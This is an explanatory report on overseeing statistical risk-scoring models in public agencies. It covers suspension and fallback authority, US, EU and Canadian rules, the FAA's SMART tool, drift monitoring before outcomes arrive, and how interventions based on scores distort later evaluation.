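Somebody on duty needs the authority to stop using the scores if they look wrong. In the family-support agency, the duty manager could suspend the score for a day after a data failure, and the head of family services could suspend it indefinitely. Neither should need the developer's consent. The agency should agree before launch on which results would trigger a longer suspension. The contract should also require the developer to keep earlier versions of the model so that the agency can carry out a rollback, which is a return to an earlier version or to the fallback procedure (the way staff decide cases without the score).

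Douglas County's staff stayed in practice with the fallback procedure because they had to handle urgent reports without a score, and the comparison teams in the trial worked as they always had. An agency that moves straight to routine use gets no such practice, and it may lose the staff it would need to run the procedure. An IT official at the US Agriculture Department has called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts, as Will reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (2026). A department in that position cannot count on people to take over when the software fails.

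Staff also need to be able to tell when the fallback applies. In Los Angeles, investigations outside the top 10% carry no score or label, so one that the model has not yet processed would look the same as one it has ranked as lower risk. A new investigation that needs an immediate response remains unprocessed until the following morning. Displaying "no score available" on unprocessed investigations would let staff tell the two apart.

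The family-support agency could rehearse its fallback procedure by switching off the score for a week without warning and asking caseworkers to use the procedure to fill that week's two or three places. The agency would learn how long the decisions take, whether staff still know the procedure, and whether the software treats a missing score as 0% and silently drops the family from the list.

### What US federal rules require

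The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), binds US federal agencies but not counties. Its main duties apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services.

Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its expected benefits against the existing process. A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system must comment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system, train the staff who use it and, where appropriate, give people a chance to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to document their compliance, and must safely discontinue any high-impact use that does not comply.

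A pilot is exempt from the usual practices if it meets four conditions. It must be limited in scale and duration. The agency's chief AI officer must certify it, and the agency must track that certification centrally. People must be able to opt in and out where possible. The agency must still apply the usual practices where practicable.

This exemption is arguably reasonable, because an agency cannot fully assess a tool's benefits before trying it. But the memorandum sets no maximum length for a pilot. The family-support agency's trial would last six years, which is hard to call limited. A six-month pilot would easily meet the condition, but the agency would learn almost nothing about foster care from it. An agency could also repeat or enlarge a pilot without ever doing the full assessment.

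Whether a system counts as high-impact can depend on who classifies it. The Small Business Administration ran a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans and left it out of its public inventory of AI uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Its inspector general considered the use high-impact, but the managers disagreed, even though the model could flag a borrower's loan as fraudulent. Under the memorandum, fraud detection in government services is presumed high-impact when the output is a principal basis for a decision, so the managers' position is defensible only if investigators rely mainly on other evidence. Pre-employment screening is also presumed high-impact, but according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), the federal personnel agency has advised that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants probably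 falls outside the category.

A chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver every year, report it to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days, and publish a summary. A Department of Homeland Security directive that took effect in September 2026 goes further. It lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, even its prohibitions, as long as the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026), Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that the directive requires no independent review, public notice or expiry date. The memorandum's reporting duties should still apply when the officer waives one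 of the memorandum's requirements, but they don't cover prohibitions that exist only in the directive.

### Europe and Canada draw the line elsewhere

Article 60 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows the provider of a high-risk system to test it on real cases for up to six months before it goes into service, with an extension of at most six more. The provider needs an approved plan and, outside law enforcement, the participants' informed consent. The Swiss trial, which enrolled refugees for three and a half years without their consent, would not have met these terms. A year is enough to study how officials react to a score, but evidence on a three-year outcome would have to come mostly from routine use.

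For routine use, Article 72 makes the provider responsible for monitoring performance throughout the system's life. Under Article 26, the agency must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. The agency must keep the system's logs for a suitable period of at least six months. If the family-support agency kept them for only six months, it would delete the first entries two and a half years before it could compare them with outcomes.

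Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems in production but not test environments. It probably wouldn't apply to a silent run, but it would apply to a field trial, because the trial's scores inform decisions about real people. This is the most useful of the three boundaries for an agency planning a trial, since the duties begin when a score can first affect someone.

### An AI tool in Washington's airspace

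In September 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, began limited use of an AI tool called SMART around Washington's three main airports. It combines about 200 data streams to help traffic managers anticipate congestion and bad weather, as Ryan reports in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (2026). In *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, the FAA justifies the tool on the grounds that it and the airlines often plan with different data, so conflicts between flights may be discovered only when the aircraft are at the gate, taxiing or already in the air.

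In early October more than two dozen House Democrats asked the FAA to pause the tool until the agency had answered questions about safety testing and oversight. They wrote that some safety workers had heard of the launch only days in advance, or not at all. On 13 October most Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate. They feared the tool could interfere with controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information", according to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* (2026).

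Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said at the launch that a human would always manage the airspace and that SMART only supplied better information. The FAA's defenders can add that SMART is a planning tool and that controllers remain responsible for safety-critical work. A poor congestion forecast should therefore cause delays more often than danger. Graham reports in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (2026) that Representative Don Beyer, one of the critics, said a conversation with the FAA's administrator had eased some of his worries. Beyer still joined the call for a pause and asked for controllers' feedback and independently verified tests.

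Duffy's answer settles who makes the decisions, but the critics were also asking how the FAA knows that the information is good. A manager with full authority can still make a bad decision because of a wrong forecast. Human control does not settle the legal position either. M-25-21 presumes that AI in traffic control systems is high-impact if it is a principal basis for decisions, and an agency can classify a use as high-impact even when a person makes the final decision. The FAA might instead treat the limited launch as a pilot. AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September* described it beforehand as an "operational demonstration", but passengers can hardly opt out of a region's airspace.

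The complaint about short notice is the easiest to assess. In Douglas County, staff had mock meetings, three hours of training and a four-week trial before the randomised trial began. In OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026), Bret Peyton of Alaska Airlines says dispatchers there were sceptical of a similar planning tool, and that it "took a while" to convince them the tool was only a decision aid. If the lawmakers' account is right, some workers in Washington had no such time to prepare.

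The FAA can test its forecasts much more easily than a child-protection agency can, because it can compare a forecast of this afternoon's congestion with the actual traffic by the evening. In a silent run, it would produce the new forecasts alongside the existing planning process without acting on them. A few weeks of this would show which forecasts were more accurate, and outside reviewers could check the results. If the FAA ran such a test before September, publishing the results would answer much of the criticism. If not, pausing to run one would take only a few weeks.

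## What can be monitored before outcomes arrive?

The family-support agency must wait three years to check its predictions against outcomes. Until then, it has to rely on the data going into the model, the scores coming out, a few early events and whatever its staff can verify by hand. These signals can reveal many problems, but most of them cannot reveal the most serious one, a change in the real risk of families whose recorded data look the same.

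### Faults in the data

The easiest things to monitor are missing values, impossible dates, late data deliveries and failed matches to earlier records. They also lead to a definite answer faster than any other early signal. Suppose the second adult in the household is normally unknown in 10 of the 50 monthly referrals. If that number jumps to 25, the cause is more likely to be a new telephone script than a change in the town's families, and a data officer can probably confirm this the same day.

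These counts miss values that are wrong but plausible. If a software update starts recording every unknown age as 0, the number of missing ages falls to zero and the model scores those people as infants. A new housing estate might bring real infants in the same month, and a chart of children's ages would show a single jump in infants. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) addresses this combination of data faults and population change, which most earlier methods assumed would not occur. The agency can tell the two apart only by opening some of the records.

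### Changes in the inputs and scores

Comparing this quarter's features with the training data shows whether different families are arriving, but not whether the model has become less accurate for them. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) trained a deliberately simple fraud model on the first month of a set of 590,540 online payments, then added random noise to three features in the five later months. The monitor detected the change in all five months, but in the first of them the noise did not make the model perform worse. Its F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of frauds caught, was 0.179 with the noise and 0.178 without. The detection rate also overstates what an agency could expect, because Solozobov compared each month with a copy of the same month without noise, which no agency has.

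*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes a method that should raise an alarm only when a change in the cases harms the model's performance. Its guarantee holds under assumptions about how the cases have changed, and an agency can't fully check those assumptions without outcomes.

The population stability index (PSI) condenses a change in the scores into one number. The agency divides the scores into bands and compares each band's share of cases in a reference period, p, with its share now, q:

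PSI = Σ (q − p) · ln(q/p)

The index is the sum of the contributions from all the bands. Suppose 50% of families used to have low scores, 30% medium scores and 20% high scores (at or above the threshold for a home-visiting place), and the shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%. The low band contributes (0.40 − 0.50) · ln(0.40/0.50), or 0.022. The medium band contributes nothing and the high band 0.041, so the index is about 0.063.

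Analysts usually treat a value below 0.1 as stable. Solozobov gives 0.2 as the usual alert level in financial services and notes that such cutoffs have no known error rates. The value here is below both, yet 15 families a month now reach the threshold for a programme with room for ten, so a simple count of recommendations would have been more useful to the agency.

The index also depends on the number of cases and bands. With 50 families a month, chance alone would push it above 0.1 about one month in twelve if there are three bands, and in most months if there are ten.

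### The same scores, twice the risk

Suppose the shares stay at 50%, 30% and 20%. Every term in the sum is zero, so the index is zero. But the courts start removing children in circumstances where they used to leave them at home, and the true risk doubles at every score. The average risk rises from 4% to 8% in the low band, from 10% to 20% in the medium band, and from 25% to 50% in the high band. Of 50 families referred in a month, about ten will have a child in foster care within three years, but the agency expects five. A family scoring 12% now has a real risk of 24%, which is above the 20% threshold, but the software does not recommend it for a place.

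Solozobov produced a similar case by relabelling more and more frauds as legitimate payments, until the recorded fraud rate in the last month was 0.2%. The model's F1 fell to 0.008, but none of the monitoring signals changed. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) also reports exactly zero change in the signals in two domains. These results were certain in advance, because the signals are calculated from the features, which had not changed. They illustrate a mathematical limit but don't show how often such changes happen.

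In practice, a change in risk may come with a change in the inputs, which would set off an alarm. But the size of the alarm is a poor guide to how much the model's performance has fallen. When Solozobov combined somewhat weaker noise with altered labels, the model's F1 was 0.041, compared with 0.123 under the stronger noise alone. Yet the monitor's overall rating was better in the combined case, because the monitor could respond only to the noise, which was weaker.

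### Estimating accuracy from the scores themselves

Confidence-based performance estimation uses a model's own scores to estimate how often it is right. If the model flags 100 cases and gives each a 60% chance of the outcome, about 60 of the flags should be correct. *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) extends this to other measures. The scores of the flagged cases add up to the expected number of correct flags, and the scores of the remaining cases add up to the expected number of missed cases.

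In the family-support agency, the ten families flagged each month have an average score of 25%, so 2.5 of the flags should be correct. The scores of the other 40 families also add up to 2.5. Estimated precision, the share of flags that are correct, is therefore 25%, and estimated recall, the share of all foster placements that the model flags, is 50%.

These estimates assume that the model's scores are still calibrated. If the true risk among the 100 cases scored at 60% has fallen to 30%, only about 30 of the flags are correct, but the estimate is still 60. Even with perfect calibration, the number of correct flags would usually vary by chance between about 50 and 70.

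Kivimäki and colleagues tested the method on eight public datasets, using 500 cases at a time, which the family-support agency would need ten months to collect. On cases like those in the training data, the average error in estimated precision was at most 1.4 points for every dataset, although the estimate from a single batch of 500 could be off by much more. The team then applied each model to a different population. The average error was about 3 points for a model predicting food-stamp receipt and under half a point for one predicting unemployment. But on data from ASSISTments, an online tutoring system, precision fell from 93.3% to 51.3% and the estimate was off by 37.5 points, so it would have shown a drop only to about 89%. The errors closely followed the loss of calibration. According to *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), calibration often deteriorates significantly when the population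 changes.

The accuracy estimates can be wrong even when the relationship between features and outcomes stays the same. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, simulated this by raising the share of hard cases from 20% to 60%. In one scenario, the accuracy of a logistic regression, a simple type of model, fell from 80% to 52%, and the estimate was off by about 27 percentage points despite careful calibration beforehand. For a more flexible model, whose accuracy fell from 92% to 87%, the estimate was off by only one point. The logistic regression's scores had been right on average for the old mix of cases, but the model had not learned the pattern that separated the two outcomes.

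One remedy is to give more weight to past cases that resemble the current ones. If families with infants rise from 20% to 40% of referrals, each past family with an infant gets a weight of 2 and each other past family gets a weight of 0.75. The method in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) uses such weights to recalibrate the scores before estimating performance. It gave the best estimates in a comparison across more than 900 combinations of datasets and models from US census data. *Confidence-based monitoring* (Kivimäki, 2025) notes that the method has no guarantee if the relationship between families' characteristics and outcomes has changed, or if new cases fall outside the range of the old ones. For example, an agency that has never had a referral from a family living in a hotel has no similar past cases to weight.

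Any estimate of a model's error rate before outcomes arrive requires an assumption, however refined the method. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that the same past records and new inputs can fit two different error rates. The table illustrates this for the shift from 50/30/20 to 40/30/30, with 1,000 past and 1,000 new families.

| Score band | Past families | Past foster placements | New families | Placements if the risk at each score is unchanged | Placements if they have become more common overall |
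|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 20 | 400 | 16 | 80 |
| Medium | 300 | 30 | 300 | 30 | 120 |
| High | 200 | 50 | 300 | 75 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 121 | 400 |

The last column assumes that 400 of the new families will have a placement and the other 600 won't, and that each group's scores are spread across the bands as they were for similar families in the past. Both explanations produce exactly the same new scores, although one implies more than three times as many placements as the other. The agency's managers may know which is more plausible, but they can't tell from the scores.

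### Outcomes that arrive early

A proxy outcome, or surrogate, is an earlier event used in place of the later outcome. The family-support agency could count families who are referred again within three months. Before relying on this count, it should check how well early referrals predicted foster care among families whose three years are already over. Suppose 200 of 1,000 past families had a new referral within three months, and 50 of those 200 (25%) later had a child in foster care. Of the other 800, 50 (about 6%) did. An early referral would then help predict placement, but half of the placements would be in families without one.

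The agency also needs to know whether the two rates move together. If the share of families referred again was about 20% in every past year while placements varied between 8% and 12%, the proxy would not have shown the changes in placements. The agency can also compare two old versions of the model and check whether the one that does better on the three-month result also does better on the three-year result.

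Early foster placements are a more direct proxy. Suppose that in past years 30% of all placements within three years of referral happened in the first six months. Among the 300 families referred in half a year, the agency would expect 30 placements within three years, nine of them within six months. A year after the launch, it can count the early placements for all 300 families. If there are 18, chance is an unlikely explanation, because a count that high would occur only about once in 200 times if the risk had not changed. The count could therefore reveal the doubled risk that leaves the stability index at zero, although it would reach 18 only about half the time if the risk had doubled.

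The method assumes that the pace of placements is stable. If the courts are simply acting faster, 18 early placements do not imply a final total of 60. Solozobov describes the same weakness in fraud detection, where early reports may also be unrepresentative because some kinds of fraud are easier to notice.

An agency can use a proxy to judge whether a tool helps only if the tool's effect on the later outcome also shows up in the proxy. A proxy that predicts individual outcomes may not meet this condition. A refugee who finds work early is probably more likely to be working later, but in the Swiss trial of GeoMatch by Bansak and colleagues, the gain appeared only after the first year. An agency that had judged GeoMatch by first-year employment would probably have dropped it.

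The link between the proxy and the outcome can also stop holding once officials act on the scores. Suppose that in the past, 40 of every 100 high-scoring families had a new referral within three months, and 25 had a child in foster care within three years. Now support workers visit these families every week and report problems that neighbours would have missed. New referrals rise to 60, while placements fall to 20 because the visits help. Judged by new referrals, the programme appears to be doing harm. If managers respond by rewarding teams for fewer referrals, staff may report less, and the number will fall without any child being safer. The agency therefore can't rely only on a link tested on past families. Where the law allows, it can also track events that its own staff neither record nor influence, such as emergency hospital admissions, which are less prone to this problem.

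### What a small audit can settle

The agency can also check a sample of recent cases by hand. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), which concerns medical images, recommends labelling a small sample when conditions have changed severely, to check the performance estimates and recalibrate if necessary. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes a method that estimates performance without outcomes and asks experts to label the most informative cases.

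Experts can check a model's predictions right away when the answer already exists. For example, a specialist can examine last week's scan, and an investigator can establish whether a benefit claim was fraudulent. But no one can establish today whether a child will be in foster care in three years. The family-support agency can still audit whether the inputs were correct and ask an experienced caseworker to assess the family without seeing the score. The caseworker may notice a danger that the model has no data on, but this assessment is also a prediction, and the caseworker and the model could both miss the same risk.

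The sample must include low-scoring families, because their cases get little further attention and errors can stay hidden. In a quarter with 150 referrals, about 30 families score above the threshold and 120 below. If the agency audits 15 from each group, each audited high-scoring family represents two families and each low-scoring one eight. If the auditors find serious input errors in three high-scoring cases and one low-scoring case, the estimated number of families with such errors is 3 × 2 + 1 × 8 = 14, or 9% of the quarter's referrals. Without this weighting, dividing four cases by 30 audits would give 13%.

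Small audits are imprecise. Six errors in a random sample of 60 families would be compatible with a true error rate from about 5% to 20%. An audit with that result is enough to show that the data need attention, but it is too small to detect a small rise in the error rate from one quarter to the next.

### How many alarms, and for whom

An agency that monitors everything will soon be investigating false alarms. If it monitored 52 features, as Solozobov did, and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm every month, it would get about 31 false alarms a year. Five indicators with a 2% monthly chance each would produce about one a year. The family-support agency could sensibly monitor unknown second adults, failed record matches, children's ages, earlier referrals and the number of families reaching the threshold. It can review early placements every six months and audits every quarter.

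Control charts, which Walter Shewhart developed at Bell Labs in the 1920s for factory production, are a simple way to set limits. Kivimäki and colleagues explain a common rule, which is to raise an alarm when a count is three standard deviations above its usual level. For unknown second adults, the usual count is 10 in 50 and the standard deviation is about 2.8, so the alarm goes off at 19.

The agency can derive a limit for the stability index from its own records. *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors* (Zhang, Bui and Apley, 2022) does this for a method that needs outcomes, by choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate and then finding the matching limit in stable past data. The agency could draw 50 families at random from its reference year, calculate the index, repeat this thousands of times and use the value that only 1% of the draws exceed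 as the limit. With three bands, the limit would be about 0.18 for 50 families a month and about 0.06 for 150 families a quarter. The quarterly limit would catch the shift from 50/30/20 to 40/30/30 slightly more than half the time. The customary limit of 0.1 is therefore too low for the monthly figures and too high for the quarterly ones.

Official guidance does not yet specify which monitoring results should trigger corrective action or who should take it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. It is mainly about generative AI, though it says the concepts apply to other machine learning. Participants wanted agreed thresholds for corrective action and said it was often unclear what the plan was once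 someone detected an anomaly. One asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The report lists the missing thresholds and plans as gaps, and who can act as an open question, but it doesn't recommend any thresholds.

The family-support agency has to decide for itself how to respond to alarms. Its data officer should check every alarm first, within two working days, because a data fault is the easiest explanation to confirm or rule out. If the data are sound, the head of family services should ask caseworkers, the courts and the main referrers what has changed. They should be asked every quarter even without an alarm, because they may know of something that can't be seen in the charts, such as a new court policy. The developer can then assess what the change means for the model, but should not decide alone that an alarm was harmless.

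Once staff have explained a change, the monitor needs a new baseline. Otherwise the same housing estate will set off the same alarm every month, and staff will start to ignore it. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and Yang, 2025) treats detection after an earlier detection as a separate problem for this kind of monitoring. The agency should also keep the original baseline. If it resets the comparison after every small change, the families it serves could gradually become very different from those in the training data without setting off an alarm.

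## Once outcomes arrive, how can drift be told apart from the model's own effect?

Three years after launching the model, the family-support agency can begin to compare the scores with the families' outcomes. By then it has sent support workers to many high-scoring families. If there are fewer placements than the model predicted, the visits may have worked, or the families' risk may have fallen for unrelated reasons.

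*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) discusses how some US school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and give them extra support. Suppose a district's model correctly gives 1,000 pupils a 40% risk of dropping out, meaning that 400 of them would drop out without help. The district offers a tutor to every pupil who scores 30% or more, so all 1,000 get one. Tutoring halves the risk, and 200 drop out.

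An analyst who compares these 200 dropouts with the predicted 400 would think that the model overstates the risk twofold. But the records would look the same whether the tutoring had prevented 200 dropouts, or had achieved nothing and the risk had fallen to 20% because local employers had stopped hiring people without diplomas. Ending the tutoring would leave 200 pupils without diplomas in the first case, but would save money and harm nobody in the second.

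*Holdout Sets for Safe Predictive Model Updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues) shows that the outcomes of cases decided with a score are not enough to work out what the risk would have been without the score. Collecting more of these records would not solve the problem. The agency needs extra information, either about cases that the score did not influence or about how much the agency's help achieves.

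### Retraining on the pupils who had tutors

The usual response to overprediction is to retrain the model on the latest records. If the district does this, the new model scores similar pupils at 20%. That is below the threshold, so next year's 1,000 pupils get no tutors and 400 drop out. The year after, retraining raises the score back to 40%.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) call this naive updating in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, and compare it to flu vaccination. When a high risk of flu leads to widespread vaccination, the next assessment finds a low risk, and a careless reader concludes that nobody needs the vaccine any more. They also show that a better method of fitting the model can lead to worse measured performance once people act on the scores, so an agency might reject an improvement.

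The swings are smaller if help increases gradually with the score. Suppose the district sets tutoring in proportion to the score, with one hour a week at 20% and two at 40%, and each weekly hour lowers the risk by ten percentage points. The table shows both policies through yearly retraining, with 1,000 new pupils each year whose risk without help is always 40%.

| Year | Score, tutoring above a threshold | Dropouts | Score, tutoring in proportion | Dropouts |
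|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 200 | 40% | 200 |
| 2 | 20% | 400 | 20% | 300 |
| 3 | 40% | 200 | 30% | 250 |
| 4 | 20% | 400 | 25% | 275 |
| Long run | Alternates | 200 or 400 | 26.7% | 267 |

In the long run, the proportional policy produces a score that is exactly right. A pupil with a score of 26.7% gets an hour and twenty minutes of tutoring, which lowers the risk from 40% to 26.7%. But the original score of 40%, which looked wrong, led to only 200 dropouts. Retraining makes the score accurate but leads to 67 more dropouts a year, although the district also pays for a third less tutoring.

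### When retraining settles down

Researchers describe these loops with a few definitions, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner set out in their survey. The loss is a penalty for a wrong prediction, such as the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that arise when that same model is in use. ("Risk" here means prediction error, not a pupil's chance of dropping out.) If θ stands for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that arise when the agency uses it, then

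PR(θ) = average loss of θ on D(θ).

A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other possible model has a lower performative risk. The score of 26.7% is stable.

Repeated retraining is guaranteed to converge to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. The sensitivity, ε, is the most the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The strong convexity, γ, is the minimum curvature of the loss with respect to the parameters, so a large γ means the best model for given data is sharply defined. The smoothness, β, is the most the slope of the loss can change when the data change by one unit. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

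In the tutoring example, the only parameter is the score. With squared loss, γ and β are equal. Raising the score by ten points lowers the dropout rate by five points, so ε is 0.5 and the condition holds. The scores of 40%, 20%, 30% and 25% are 13.3, 6.7, 3.3 and 1.7 points from the stable value, so the distance halves every year.

The threshold policy fails the condition, because the smallest step across 30% changes the dropout rate by 20 points. No score is stable, because any score of 30% or more leads to a dropout rate of 20%, and any lower score leads to 40%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that in the 1950s Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon found that at least one published prediction will come true if the outcome responds to predictions without jumps. Real officials don't follow thresholds exactly, which smooths the response somewhat. But an agency can rarely measure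 ε, and for many models, including neural networks, the loss does not have the required shape.

These definitions don't consider how many pupils graduate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken a stable model to an echo chamber because the data it produces never contradict it. Optimality is no safer as a goal. In the proportional example, the score with the lowest performative risk is 32.5%, although only 23.8% of pupils would drop out at that score. The exaggerated score leads to more tutoring and therefore fewer dropouts, and dropout is easier to predict when it is rarer.

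Here the exaggeration happens to help pupils. If an agency withdraws help from people with high scores, the same search for accuracy could lead it to choose a model that makes them fail more reliably. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) shows this effect in a simplified mathematical model. When outcomes move in the direction of the predictions, minimising performative risk biases the predictions and pushes the outcome rate towards 0 or 100%.

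### A higher AUC and twenty more failures

Discrimination can be just as misleading. Suppose a job-training programme coaches two groups of 100 people each, and 20 people in the first group and 30 in the second fail the final exam. A model assigns the same risk of failure to everyone in the first group and a higher one to everyone in the second. Among the 7,500 pairs of one person who failed and one who passed, the model ranks 2,400 correctly and ties on 3,700. With each tie counted as half a correct ranking, its AUC is 0.57.

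The programme then has to save money, so it keeps coaching only for those most likely to pass and withdraws it from the second group, where 50 people fail. The AUC rises to 0.66 because the groups now differ more, but 20 more people have failed.

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) analyse such cases in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. Their main example is a hospital that reserves palliative radiotherapy for the cancer patients it expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours lose the treatment because they have the worst outlook, even though their tumours respond best to it. They die sooner than before, so the model appears to discriminate better. In simulations, harmful models of this kind arose without extreme treatment effects, and some raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

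If nobody in the training example had coaching at first, 20 people in the first group and 50 in the second would fail, and the AUC would be 0.66. Coaching the second group would then cut its failures to 30 and the AUC to 0.57. An agency that treats a falling AUC as a sign of decay would abandon a model that had just helped prevent 20 failures.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, in a simple setting, one can tell harm from benefit using the change in AUC if one also knows whether the predicted outcome is good or bad and whether everyone or no one received the treatment before the model was introduced. The setting has a single yes/no feature and the same mix of people before and after the model's introduction. Few public agencies treated everyone alike before they had a model, and the team recommends this method only for checking afterwards whether a model has done harm.

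They also prove that, in this setting, a model well calibrated both before and after deployment has changed no outcomes. If 40% of the tutored pupils still drop out, the tutoring has achieved nothing. But this reasoning fails under drift. If the pupils' underlying risk had doubled to 80%, tutoring that halved it would also have left 400 dropouts. The score would look perfectly calibrated, and the district might cancel a programme that was keeping 400 pupils in school.

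### Monitoring the cases that got no help

An agency can look for drift among people whom it scored but did not help. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, work out when this is sound. Overall error rates for these people are misleading because most of them have low scores, so the agency has to compare predictions with outcomes among people with the same score. For example, the district would check whether about 40% of the pupils who scored 40% and had no tutor dropped out.

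Even this comparison needs one of two assumptions. The first, conditional exchangeability, is that among pupils with the same score, and the same values for any other recorded facts the analyst takes into account, the decision to offer a tutor is unrelated to how they would have fared without one. This would hold if pupils missed out only because their schools ran out of tutors, but not if teachers passed over pupils whose parents were already paying for lessons.

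The second assumption allows that kind of selection as long as its effect stays constant. For example, pupils without tutors who scored 40% may always have dropped out at a rate of 30%, because teachers are good at spotting who can manage alone. If the rate rises to 40%, the risk at that score has probably gone up by ten percentage points. But if the only change is that teachers have become worse at spotting these pupils, the rise is a false alarm.

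The more closely officials follow a model, the fewer high-scoring people go without help. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, deterioration generally took longer to detect when trust in the model was greater. This method cannot be used in the tutoring example, because every pupil with a score of 40% gets a tutor.

Feng and colleagues also applied their method to a model that predicts nausea after surgery, using the records of 2,434 patients. They simply assumed conditional exchangeability. Monitoring started in December 2019, and the method raised an alarm in late 2020. By then the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. When the team retrained the model continually, the method raised no alarm. The AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.59, which was still not far above chance.

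### Predicting the risk with and without help

The district could also use a model that gives two predictions for each pupil, a 40% risk of dropping out without a tutor and a 20% risk with one. It would then predict 200 dropouts among 1,000 tutored pupils. If 300 dropped out, the district would know that something had changed, but not what. The risk without a tutor might have risen to 60%, or tutoring might now reduce the risk by only a quarter instead of half.

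Many people already read an ordinary score as the risk a person would face without help. *Invited Commentary* (Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia, 2021) points out that this reading can be wrong even for a first model, because some people in its training data began treatment after the prediction date. To correct for this, the developer needs an estimate of the treatment's effect. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* says that the ideal source is a randomised trial, but that ordinary records can serve if analysts adjust for confounders, which are factors that affect both who gets help and how they fare. For example, if schools give tutors to the pupils they worry about most, tutored pupils may drop out more often than others, and an unadjusted analysis would suggest that tutoring does harm.

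The estimated effect must also apply to the agency's own population. When a model scores the same people repeatedly, it can count an effect twice, a problem Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*. For example, a patient starts taking medication, and their blood pressure falls from 140 to 130. At the next visit, the model lowers its estimate of the patient's risk once for the medication and again for the lower blood pressure, even though the medication caused the drop. A model that scored pupils every term could likewise count tutoring twice if tutoring improves attendance.

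One remedy is to keep using the blood pressure from before treatment. Sperrin and colleagues tested this on the records of 4 million people in the UK. The remedy made the predictions consistent over time, and the model discriminated as well as before. But it assumes that blood pressure would have stayed the same without treatment, which becomes less plausible every year.

These predictions are also harder to check. Keogh and Van Geloven (2024), in *Prediction Under Interventions*, explain that the standard checks don't apply to ordinary records, because some people received a different treatment from the one the prediction assumes. Such models also rely on assumptions that can't be verified, according to *Making predictions under interventions*, a study of heart-disease risk in New Zealand. An agency can reasonably use this approach if it records who received its programme and already has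 a sound trial of it, because without the trial the programme's effect would be unknown.

### What a holdout set costs

A holdout set is a randomly chosen group of live cases that officials decide without the score. It needs far weaker assumptions than the other methods, but some people may lose help. Suppose the district holds out 100 of its 1,000 pupils and, without a score, none of them would get a tutor. About 40 would then drop out instead of 20.

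In return, the district gets an estimate of the risk without help. Its standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or about 5 points, so a result of 40% would have a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 50%. This is precise enough to rule out a fall in the risk to 20%, but not a fall to 35%. Halving the standard error would take 400 pupils and lead to 80 extra dropouts.

The district can now compare the two groups.

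| Dropout rate, held-out pupils | Dropout rate, tutored pupils | Likeliest explanation | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | No drift, and tutoring halves the risk | Keep the model |
| 20% | 20% | The risk has fallen, and tutoring has no visible effect | Lower the scores and review the tutoring |
| 60% | 30% | The risk has risen, and tutoring still halves it | Update the model from the held-out pupils |
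| 40% | 30% | No drift, but tutoring has become less effective | Keep the scores and review the tutoring |

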